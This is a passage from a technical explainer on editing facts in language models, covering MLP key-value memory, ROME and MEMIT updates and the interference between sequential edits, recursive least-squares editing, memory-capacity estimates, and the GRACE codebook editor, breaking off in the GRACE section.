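# Side-memory and codebook editors as an alternative to writing facts into a model's weights

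## How an MLP stores facts and how editors are scored

Model editing means correcting particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model learns facts from a huge body of text, and some are wrong from the start or go out of date. Retraining is slow and expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) cites 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million for Meta's LLaMA. In the paper's own timings on GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, most editors needed less than a second per correction.

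Each correction, or edit, is a prompt paired with the answer the model should now produce. A weight editor stores the edit by changing the model's existing weights. A side-memory editor freezes those weights and keeps the edit in a separate store, which it searches with a matching rule when a prompt comes in. With thousands of edits, side memories usually retain more of them than weight editors do. Whether this means the model's own weights had filled up depends on what it means for a weight matrix to hold a fact, and on how researchers count the facts that survive.

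### One matrix as a memory

Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector, a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention copies information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which many papers call the feed-forward layer, then works on each token's vector separately and adds its result to it. Leaving out some minor terms, the MLP computes

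MLP(x) = W σ(Ux)

The matrix U maps the token's vector x to a longer vector, σ applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and W maps the result back to the original length. The longer vector is typically four times as long as x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In LLaMA-2-7B, a common test model for editors, x has 4,096 entries and the longer vector has 11,008, so a single W contains about 45 million numbers.

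Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that MLP blocks, which hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, work as memories. On their account, each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching part of the second matrix is a value that favors certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, took the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for common patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in the top layer, for example, responded to passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key at most about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance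 but still low. A typical input also activated hundreds of these memories per layer.

Editors mostly rely on a different version of the idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole stretched vector, k = σ(Ux), as one key and the vector that W returns for it, v, as the value. W is then a linear associative memory, a single matrix for which Wk = v holds, at least approximately, for a long list of key-value pairs.

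In their example, GPT completes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". When the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the MLP in some middle layer forms a key k that identifies the tower. Multiplying k by W gives a value v that carries properties of the tower, including its city. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To change the city to Paris, an editor first searches for a vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP returned it at that point. It then changes W so that Wk = v*. ROME, the editor that Meng and colleagues built on this idea, and its successor MEMIT use formulas that make this change while altering the values for other keys as little as possible.

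The evidence for this picture comes from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, so that GPT-2 XL tended to get the fact wrong, and then restored single internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for 1.6.

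That supports a role for the MLPs, but it does not show that each fact is stored in its own separate place. Edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer about Seattle's landmark. The middle layers are also not always the best place to edit. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) tried 1,000 separate edits at each layer of Llama-3-8B and got the best scores at layer 1, the second of the model's 32 layers.

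### The editing task and its three scores

Let f₀ be the original model and f_T the model after T edits. The scope of the edits is the set of prompts that should now get a new answer, including rewordings of the edited prompts. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that f_T(x) should be the new answer for any prompt x inside the scope and should equal f₀(x) for any x outside it. In sequential editing, also known as lifelong editing, the editor applies each edit to the model left by the previous one, and researchers score all the edits at the end.

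The usual test set is ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a collection of questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia facts. One record pairs "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" with the target answer "South America". The island is actually in Antarctica, but an editor's score depends only on whether the model gives the listed target. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that get their target after all T edits, so this record counts if the final model answers that exact question with "South America". Generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts, here "On which continent is Berkner Island located?". Locality is the share of prompts outside the edits for which the answer is unchanged. For this record the locality prompt is "who gets the golden boot if its a tie?", and the edited model should give the same answer as the original. Retention is reliability on earlier edits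 after later ones have been made. It falls as the number of edits grows, and the argument about full weights is meant to explain this decline.

These definitions allow different scoring methods, which can produce very different results. Many papers compute reliability with teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer at each step and is tested only on the next one, so a wrong first word doesn't affect the rest. In ordinary use the model has to continue from its own output, which is why *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with six editors and three models, making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Average reliability on ZsRE was 0.956 under the customary scoring, but 0.438 when the prompt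 included task instructions, the model generated freely and stopped by itself, and a second language model judged the answer.

On Llama-2-7B, ROME fell from 0.964 to 0.741, while two side-memory editors fell much further, GRACE from 0.986 to 0.033 and WISE from 0.999 to 0.139. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to edited models that gave the right answer and then continued with false statements. Forgetting did not contribute, because each model had received only one edit. A side memory's near-perfect reliability score may therefore mean only that the model produces the right tokens when the tester supplies the exact prompt and cuts the answer off at the right length.

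Some papers measure locality by comparing the edited model with the original, as the definition requires, but others compare it with a reference answer in the data set. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 ZsRE locality questions and found that, before any editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers matched the reference on only about a third of them. A common token-by-token score gave the unedited model 40.6% on the questions where it matched and 37.6% where it did not, so the score has little to do with the model's actual answers. In the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, the unedited model scored 24.2% on ZsRE locality and every edited version scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Meng and colleagues noted that ZsRE's locality questions cover a vast range of topics, whereas editing is most likely to cause damage on closely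 related subjects. They built CounterFact, which has 21,919 false statements to insert, along with test questions about neighboring subjects. Its success measure is also lenient, because the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one.

### Joint, batched and one-at-a-time edits

An editor can insert a thousand facts jointly, in batches, or one at a time. Joint editing computes a single update for all the facts. Batched sequential editing splits them into groups and inserts each group into the model that resulted from the previous edit. One-at-a-time editing is the same process with a batch size of one, and it is the closest of the three to correcting errors as users report them.

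A joint update can optimize one matrix for all the new keys at once. An editor that works one edit at a time solves a small problem at each step, and unless it has some protection for earlier edits, step 500 takes no account of the facts written in steps 1 to 499.

Wang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B. Reliability was 0.04 when they made the edits one at a time and 0.69 when they made them in batches. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports a wider gap for 10,000 ZsRE facts on GPT-J. MEMIT scored 96.7% when it inserted the facts in one joint update, while ROME scored 21.0% inserting them one at a time, which is below the unedited model's 26.4%. These two results differ both in method and in whether the facts were inserted together, so they can't show how much each difference contributed to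 the gap.

The best batch size has varied across studies and editing methods. Yoon and colleagues made the same 4,096 CounterFact edits to one layer of Llama-3 with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. The single batch of 4,096 had the worst edit success, though it disturbed neighboring facts less, and batches of 1,024 gave the best balance between the two. Yang and colleagues used at most 1,000 edits, a different data set and stricter scoring. They found that MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. Small batches worked better for the fine-tuning method they tested, which trains the weights directly on the new answers.

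A reliability figure therefore means little without its batch size. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) recommends testing each editor at several sizes. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tests the two settings separately, with joint batches of 500 to 10,000 facts in one experiment and runs of 100 to 5,000 single edits in another. Comparing one editor's joint score with another's one-at-a-time score favors the editor scored jointly, whether it is a weight editor or a side memory.

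### The two families and the inference from them

Weight editors include ROME, MEMIT and plain fine-tuning. Some side-memory editors keep a codebook, a list that pairs stored activations with learned replacements or corrections. Others train a spare copy of a weight matrix, or train adapters, which are small added modules that can be switched on for some inputs. In all side-memory editors, a router determines whether each input uses the side memory and which part it uses.

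Hartvigsen and colleagues argue for this design on the practical grounds that if the original weights never change, an input that matches no stored edit gets the original behavior. The retention figures also seem to support it. After 1,000 one-at-a-time ZsRE edits on LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured reliability of 0.93 for GRACE, which uses a codebook, 0.77 for WISE, which trains a copied matrix, and 0.01 for ROME. Wang and colleagues describe the problem partly in terms of "knowledge density", the number of facts per parameter, and say that too many edits in a limited parameter space will conflict. One might infer that side memories last longer because the weights are full.

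The pattern has exceptions even in the same experiment. DEFER, a side-memory editor that sends some prompts to a small second model, kept only 0.03 of its edits. Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to important weights kept 0.76, about as many as WISE, although its locality was only 0.08. Under the stricter scoring of Yang and colleagues, another fine-tuning method scored 0.531 on Llama-2-7B after 1,000 edits from their own question set, ahead of WISE at 0.195 and GRACE at 0.015. That method also badly damaged the unrelated answers, while GRACE left them all intact.

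### Saturation, interference and drift

Suppose retention does fall as a weight editor works through its list. At least three different things could be happening inside the model.

Saturation is the state in which no setting of the weights could hold all the required associations. Linear algebra gives a rough limit for one matrix. W has one column for each entry of the key, which makes 11,008 columns in LLaMA-2-7B, so at most 11,008 keys can be linearly independent. When the keys are linearly independent, some W maps them exactly to any chosen values. With more than 11,008 keys, such a W is no longer guaranteed to exist. The model's original knowledge takes up some of this capacity, but the practical limit could be higher because a value only has to be close enough to produce the right word.

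Interference is a change in one association caused by writing another, because their keys are not orthogonal (at right angles). It can happen even when the memory has room for both associations. A toy memory with two-entry keys and single-number values shows how. The first fact has key (1, 0) and value 1, and the weights (1, 0) store it. The second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 0, but the current weights return 0.6 for that key. The smallest change that fixes this gives weights of (0.64, −0.48), and the first key then returns 0.64 instead of 1. The weights (1, −0.75) would have stored both facts exactly. The memory saturates only when a third fact is added, such as one with key (0, 1) and value 1, because no two weights satisfy all three.

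Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the same effect for ROME-style edits. The damage to an earlier fact is the sum, over all later edits, of the size of each edit's correction multiplied by the overlap between its key and the earlier fact's key. The overlap is measured after a rescaling that evens out the directions keys commonly share. They found overlap in every layer of every model they examined, and less of it in larger models. They attributed the overlap to limited capacity, because a network with more facts than dimensions has to store some of them in directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Interference is easy to confuse with saturation because crowding makes overlap more likely, but overlap can destroy edits even when some matrix could still hold them all.

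Drift is the accumulated movement of weights and activations away from the original model. Later layers were trained on the original outputs of earlier ones, so enough change upstream can leave them with inputs they handle badly. For this reason, MEMIT, which edits several layers, has to recompute its activations after changing each one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tracked drift as the distance between an edited layer's weights and its original weights. This distance averaged about 8 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary ROME edits and was roughly 400 times as large for the rare edits that disabled the model outright.

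Saturation, interference and drift should produce different patterns of failure. If the weights are saturated, the order of insertion should not matter. The same facts should also fail in a joint update, no better weight editor should be able to fit them into the same matrix, and a wider matrix should raise the limit. Interference should most affect the oldest edits and those whose keys resemble later ones, and it should shrink when an editor solves for all the facts together or protects the earlier keys. Drift should harm abilities that have no special resemblance to the edits, such as ordinary language tasks and the model's capacity to take new edits. The harm should depend more on the total size of the changes than on their number, so smaller updates should help even for the same facts.

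A codebook would retain facts better in all three cases, because each entry adds its own storage, writing one entry need not overwrite another, and the original weights don't change. Its better retention is therefore not evidence for saturation in particular. Cases where a different method writes the same facts into the same weights are more informative.

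## ROME and MEMIT: why repeated weight edits erase one another

MEMIT can write the same facts into the same weights either one at a time or all together, so we can use it to compare sequential edits with a single batch edit. Like ROME, it finds a new version of the MLP matrix W by least squares, and the formulas for both editors show how each edit affects the facts already stored in W.

### The rank-one update

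Suppose W already maps a long list of keys, the columns of a matrix K, to their values, the columns of V, as closely as any matrix can. In other words, W makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

The matrix C describes which directions are common among the keys. Nobody has a list of the keys for everything stored in a model's weights, so editors estimate C from the model's activations on ordinary text. Hu and colleagues used Wikipedia.

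ROME then considers all the matrices that map a new key k exactly to its new value v, and picks the one with the smallest error on the old pairs. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ of the same length as v, changes the condition to

Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtracting the first condition from the second leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

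The requirement that Ŵk = v then fixes the multiplier:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is the gap between the target value and the value W currently returns. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ times the number kᵀC⁻¹q. ROME limits the damage to old facts through the factor C⁻¹, which weakens the change along the directions that ordinary keys use most. The damage is zero only for keys where kᵀC⁻¹q is zero.

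MEMIT drops the exact constraint. It weighs errors on the new pairs against errors on the old ones, and it can take many new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, the update is

Ŵ = W + (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The scale of C sets how much the old pairs count. MEMIT also spreads each correction over several layers. In the WISE experiments on LLaMA-2-7B, it edited layers 4 to 8, while ROME edited a single layer.

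### What later edits do to earlier ones

In a sequence of ROME edits, edit i adds Λᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ to whatever matrix the previous edit left behind. Hu and colleagues add up these changes over n edits and multiply the result by the key of an earlier edit j. The output for that key is now

vⱼ + Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, summed over i = j + 1, …, n

Here δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ is the correction that edit i had to make, and

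p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

is the overlap between the two keys. The newest edit has no later edits to disturb it, and the oldest has the most. A fact the model knew before any editing gets the same kind of sum, starting from i = 1.

The overlap p is the dot product of the two edits' whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the later key. Whitening multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), which rescales the space so that ordinary keys vary equally in all directions. When the whitened keys are at right angles, p is 0 and the later edit doesn't change the earlier one, but when they are identical, p is 1 and the later edit's whole correction also applies to the earlier fact.

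A small example shows why the whitening matters. Keys have two entries, values are single numbers, and the weights start at (0, 0). C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means ordinary keys vary more in their first entry. The first edit has key k = (2, 1) and value 1. Then C⁻¹k is (0.5, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 2, so the weights become (0.25, 0.5), which return 1 for that key.

Suppose the second edit has key (2, −1) and value 1. The two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but whitening turns them into the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The edit changes the weights to (0.5, 0), which still return exactly 1 for the first key.

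Suppose instead that the second edit has key (4, 1) and value 0. Its whitened key is (2, 1), so its overlap with the first key is 3/5, or 0.6. Before the edit, the memory returns 1.5 for the new key, so the correction is −1.5. By the formula, the output for the first key becomes 1 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = 0.1, which matches the output of the updated weights, (−0.05, 0.2). This one edit cuts the first key's output by 90%, although the weights (−0.5, 2) would have returned the correct value for both keys.

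### How fast the interference grows

Hu and colleagues write in their introduction that interference will accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity. The sum does gain one term with every edit, but the terms need not point the same way. Suppose the overlaps have an average of zero and are independent of one another and of the corrections. The cross terms then cancel on average, and the typical size of the sum after n edits is

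σ d √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the overlaps and d is the typical size of a correction. With σ = 0.05, for example, the disturbance reaches half the size of a typical correction after 100 edits and 1.6 times that size after 1,000. If every term had the same sign and direction, overlaps of 0.05 would give 5 and 50 times.

The paper's measurements fit the square-root case better. Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair of 128 CounterFact facts in 11 models. The overlaps averaged zero, with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The appendix they cite for linear growth reports one experiment, in which they repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME and tracked the model's confidence in unrelated facts. The confidence fell until the model lost those facts, but they did not derive a growth rate there.

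Research on how MLPs store facts supports the same conclusion. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) study cross-talk, the combined contribution of all other facts to the output for one fact. For an MLP of fixed size with randomly oriented keys, their bound on cross-talk grows as √(F log F), where F is the number of facts. They analyze facts stored together, not edits made in sequence, but cross-talk is a sum of the same kind of overlap.

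Real editing can still do worse than √n, because the tails of the distribution contain some very large overlaps. In the first layer of GPT-J, p is 1.00 for "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", so changing one man's native language in that layer also changes the other's. p is also 1.00 for "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1". Hu and colleagues attribute these matches to related meanings. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same characters. Hu and colleagues read the key at the last token of the name, and GPT-J's first MLP processes that token before attention has added any context.

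Apart from these matches, the overlaps in that layer are small. The twentieth-highest of more than 16,000 values is 0.07. If overlaps were independent and of that size, about 200 later edits would disturb a fact by as much as one typical correction. This estimate is rough because ROME usually edits deeper layers, where Hu and colleagues found more overlap. Still, it suggests that many small, independent disturbances are not enough to explain a collapse within 100 edits.

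One possible explanation is that the corrections themselves grow. Each δᵢ is the gap between the target and what the current matrix returns. Once the matrix has gone wrong, new edits need larger corrections, which do more damage to everything else. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that when an editor does not account for earlier edits, the weights grow at most linearly with the number of edits, provided that keys and corrections stay within fixed limits. They add that those limits can rise with the weights near collapse. A run of edits about similar subjects could also produce overlaps that are positive on average, which would make the interference grow linearly.

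### The collapse on ZsRE

In the WISE experiments, Wang and colleagues made up to 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B. Each cell gives reliability first and locality second.

| Edits | ROME, one at a time | MEMIT, one at a time | MEMIT, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.76 / 0.85 |
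| 1,000 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.62 |

The unedited model scored 0.36 on these questions. After 100 ROME edits, it scored only 0.23 on the questions the edits were meant to fix, and just 4% of its answers to unrelated questions matched the original model's. Besides overwriting some edits with others, ROME had damaged the model as a whole, as drift would.

The same happened with longer texts. Wang and colleagues replaced up to 600 inaccurate passages with sentences from Wikipedia and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the target text a higher probability. The unedited LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 27.4. One ROME edit lowered it to 1.7, but 600 edits raised it to 104.9. MEMIT ended at 107.6 when it made the edits one at a time and at 13.5 when it made them together.

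The paper calls the joint version MEMIT-MASS. The appendix describes inserting all the collected edits into the original model in a single operation. The batch in the last row of the table therefore held all 1,000 edits, although the paper does not state the batch size. Every other method in the comparison had a batch size of one.

The gap between the two MEMIT columns is strong evidence against saturation as the cause of the collapse. Both versions write the same facts to the same matrices in the same five layers. The joint run kept 69% of the 1,000 edits, so those matrices can hold far more than the 4% kept by the one-at-a-time run, and a lack of room can't explain the loss. At 100 edits, when there should be even more room, joint MEMIT scored 0.76 and the one-at-a-time version scored 0.02. On Mistral-7B, another model of similar size, joint MEMIT scored 0.73 at both 100 and 1,000 edits,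 while the one-at-a-time version scored 0.00 and 0.04.

Joint MEMIT's failed edits are harder to interpret. It missed 16% of edits even when each was the only edit, and crowding can't explain those failures. But on LLaMA-2-7B its reliability also fell as the batch grew, to 0.64 at 2,000 edits and 0.58 at 3,000, and locality fell to 0.47. Crowding might explain this decline, and so might MEMIT's formula, which gives up some accuracy on new facts to protect old ones.

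Liu and colleagues saw a similar contrast over a longer run of CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One-at-a-time MEMIT had failed by 2,000 edits, as had AlphaEdit, a later weight editor that partly protects earlier edits. Joint editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

### A one-at-a-time update that gives the joint answer

Joint editing needs all the corrections in advance. An editor can reach the same matrix one edit at a time, however, if it keeps a record of the keys it has already written. When MEMIT makes edits one at a time, it computes

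Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ (C + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹

Recursive least squares, a standard method for updating a fit as new data arrive, computes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ Sₜ⁻¹, where Sₜ = C + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ

The only difference is that Sₜ also contains the keys of all earlier edits, so the update protects those keys in the same way as the keys of the model's original knowledge.

The proof takes a few lines. The joint least-squares solution for the first t edits satisfies

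Wₜ Sₜ = W₀ C + v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ

Compared with the same equation for t − 1 edits, the right-hand side has gained only the term vₜkₜᵀ. Therefore WₜSₜ = Wₜ₋₁Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ. Replacing Sₜ₋₁ with Sₜ − kₜkₜᵀ gives

Wₜ Sₜ = Wₜ₋₁ Sₜ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

Multiplying by Sₜ⁻¹ gives the recursive update. Edits made one at a time, in any order, therefore produce exactly the joint matrix, as long as the keys and target values stay fixed.

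In the small example above, ROME's second edit lowered the output for the first key from 1 to 0.1. If we divide C by 100, each edit counts for more relative to the old keys. ROME's result doesn't change, because the scale of C cancels out of its formula. Recursive least squares now gives weights of about (−0.46, 1.88), which return 0.95 for the first key and 0.03 for the second, against targets of 1 and 0. Solving for both edits together gives the same weights.

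Two groups have applied this idea to language models. Liu and colleagues proved the equivalence for MEMIT's objective and tested the resulting editor with one edit per step. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 94.8% on ZsRE after 1,000 edits and 90.9% after 10,000. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.5% to 70.5% over the same stretch.

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLSEdit, an editor that adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, RLSEdit scored 89.9%, compared with 47.6% for ROME and 49.7% for MEMIT. Random guessing would score about 50% on CounterFact's lenient measure. The gap was wider on ZsRE, where RLSEdit scored 81.2%, ROME 1.5% and MEMIT 1.0%.

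The record of old keys, Sₜ, does not grow with the number of edits, because each new key is added into the same matrix. For one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, though, Sₜ has 11,008 rows and columns, or about 121 million numbers, nearly three times as many as W. ROME and MEMIT already need a matrix C of this size for editing. The model doesn't use either matrix when it answers prompts.

An editor can also score high on the edited prompts while changing the model's other answers. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the editor from Liu and colleagues scored 91.3% on the edits themselves, 49.0% on rephrased prompts and 8.8% on locality. The rephrasing and locality scores were already low after 1,000 edits, at 54.4% and 11.3%, so the number of edits is not the main reason they are low.

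### Why real edits depart from the joint solution

The equality depends on keys and targets staying fixed, but in a real model both can change. The key for an edit comes from the layers below the edited matrix, so if an editor changes only one layer, the keys entering that layer stay the same. MEMIT changes five layers, and a new matrix in layer 4 alters the keys that reach layers 5 to 8, including those of earlier edits. The record in Sₜ is then based on keys that the model no longer produces.

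On a model that already contains hundreds of edits, the search for a target value v that produces the new answer can end at a different vector than it would on the original model. Rounding errors also build up over thousands of recursive steps.

Liu and colleagues extract the keys and targets with a saved copy of the original weights, which keeps them fixed. They note that this guarantees the joint solution only when the editor changes one layer or the edited layers have independent objectives. With MEMIT's usual links between layers, the result can differ from the joint solution, though they report that it still performs well and sometimes better.

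The RLSEdit results suggest that some interference remains. In a true joint solution, the order of the edits makes no difference, so old edits should do as well as new ones. After all 10,000 edits, RLSEdit scored 71.2% on the first 500 and 81.3% on the first 4,000, both below its 89.9% for the whole set. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did even worse on these early edits.

### How much one matrix could hold

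If ROME failed because the matrix was saturated, it should have failed near the matrix's capacity. One estimate of that capacity for a LLaMA-2-7B matrix is about 10⁴ facts, based on its limit of 11,008 linearly independent keys. The estimate assumes that each key has to return an exact vector.

In practice the right word only has to score higher than every other word. Under this condition, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) show in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a d × d matrix can store about d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, when the input and output vectors point in random directions. If the inputs are orthogonal instead, the limit is d. Their construction multiplies each output vector by its input vector and adds up the results. The associations overlap slightly, but the right output still scores highest.

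They also trained such memories to at least 99% accuracy and found that storing N associations took a number of parameters proportional to N log N. If the constant of proportionality is close to one, the 45 million parameters of the LLaMA-2-7B matrix could store about 3 million associations.

Counting bits leads to a similar figure. Choosing one of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary takes about 15 bits. If each parameter can hold one bit of factual knowledge, an assumption chosen to give round numbers, then 45 million parameters can hold 3 million one-token answers, or fewer if the answers are longer. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, with a fixed number of bits per parameter, the parameters needed for F facts grow at least in proportion to F times the logarithm of the number of possible answers.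 They cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, among others, as evidence that trained language models store facts at this optimal rate.

Garcia and colleagues later built MLPs that reach the same rate for randomly oriented keys and values. Real keys form clusters, which require more parameters. In their formula, the number of parameters needed grows with the square of the cross-talk penalty, so clusters that triple the penalty cut the capacity to about a ninth. The model's original knowledge also takes up space. These effects could greatly lower the estimate of 3 million.

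ROME, however, kept only 23% of its edits after 100. Those 100 edits are about a hundredth of the number of independent keys and less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate from bits. An edit also often replaces an answer that the matrix already stores, so it may need little extra room. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, on the same scale as the key count for one matrix, and spread them over five layers. The score declined slowly, with no sudden drop.

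Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of capacity more directly. They trained a one-layer transformer on a synthetic task about books and their authors, then changed 10% of the facts. Their score combines success on the changed facts, the unchanged facts and rephrased prompts. AlphaEdit, the best of the existing weight editors they tried, scored 0.55. Replacing the MLP with a new one trained on the revised list of facts raised the score to 0.999. The revised list was no longer than the original, so lack of capacity does not explain the weight editors' failure. Replacing the MLP this way is not feasible for a large language model, though, because it requires a complete list of what the MLP should store.

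### Where superposition still limits editing

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition, the storage of more facts than there are dimensions, is the fundamental reason lifelong editing fails. The case for a real limit is strong if an edit has to be lossless, meaning that it leaves every other association exactly as it was. If an editor changes W by D, all the original values stay the same only if DK = 0. But ROME's formula uses C⁻¹, which exists only if the original keys span the key space, and in that case DK = 0 only if D = 0. Any edit that changes the matrix must therefore change the value for at least one original key, even if it uses joint editing or recursive least squares.

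Models tolerate such changes because the right answer normally outscores the alternatives by some margin. Superposition reduces that margin. In the analysis by Garcia and colleagues, the margin is the signal from the fact itself minus the cross-talk from all the others, so it shrinks as the memory fills. Attention also delivers slightly inaccurate keys, and in their experiments a transformer could use its MLP reliably only when the margins were well above zero. As more facts are stored, edits that would have been harmless earlier can therefore change the model's answers.

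This limit comes with the large capacity, because the d² result from Nichani and colleagues relies on overlapping keys. A matrix that holds millions of facts can't also store each one along a direction that later edits leave unchanged.

No editor can separate two subjects that have the same key in the layer it edits. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, for example, have the same key in GPT-J's first layer, so no matrix there can return different values for them, however little it already stores. The editor has to find a layer where the model distinguishes between the two.

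These limits fit the slow losses in the joint and recursive runs better than ROME's collapse within 100 edits. The interference that Hu and colleagues derive depends on where the keys lie and on a matrix C that stays fixed throughout the sequence. Recursive least squares replaces C with Sₜ, which reduces the effect of each new edit on earlier ones even when the keys are the same.

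## GRACE: a codebook of corrected activations

Recursive least squares protects earlier edits, but all the edits still share one matrix. GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing), Hartvigsen and colleagues' side-memory editor, leaves that matrix unchanged and stores corrections in a separate list. Each edit requires only the prompt and the right answer, not rephrasings or a sample of unrelated text.

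### One lookup in one layer

GRACE wraps a single layer of the model. In most tests this is the second matrix of an MLP, the W of the earlier formulas. Each entry in its codebook has four parts:

- a key, which is the activation that entered the wrapped layer when the model read the edited prompt
- a value, which is the vector the layer should return instead of its usual output
- the target answer
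- a deferral radius, which sets how close another activation must come to count as a match

When a new prompt produces the activation h, GRACE finds the nearest key kᵢ by ordinary Euclidean distance. The layer then returns

vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and Wh otherwise

where vᵢ and εᵢ are the value and radius stored with that key.

In GPT-style models, GRACE looks up the activation at the last token of the prompt and replaces the output at that same token. For "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GRACE takes its key at "of", whereas ROME does so at the end of "Space Needle". By the last token, the model has processed the whole prompt, and it predicts the first word of the answer from there. Attention in the layers above can carry the new value to later words. For classification, Hartvigsen and colleagues copy the value to every token.

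To create a value, GRACE starts from a random vector and adjusts only that vector by gradient descent, usually for 100 steps, so that the model gives the target answer.

### Adding, expanding and splitting entries

A new edit does not always get its own entry. Let d be the distance from its activation to the nearest key, ε that key's radius, and ε₀ the starting radius for new entries. GRACE follows three rules:

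- **Add.** If d is greater than ε + ε₀, or the codebook is empty, GRACE creates an entry with radius ε₀.
- **Expand.** If d is smaller and the two answers match, GRACE increases the old entry's radius to ε + ε₀ and creates nothing.
- **Split.** If d is smaller and the answers differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to d/2.

Suppose ε₀ is 1 and all activations lie on a line. The first edit sets the answer to "Who designed the Queen Victoria Building?" to "George McRae", and its activation is at 0. GRACE adds an entry there with radius 1. The second edit rewords the question and has its activation at 1.5. This is outside the radius but closer than the sum of the radius and ε₀, which is 2. Since the answer is the same, GRACE expands the radius to 2, so that one entry covers both wordings.

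The third edit is about a different building, has a different answer and is at 2.5. Since 2.5 is less than 2 + 1 = 3, GRACE splits the space by adding a second key at 2.5 and giving both entries a radius of 1.25. A prompt at 0.9 now gets "George McRae", a prompt at 2.2 gets the other architect, and a prompt at −3 gets the original model's answer.

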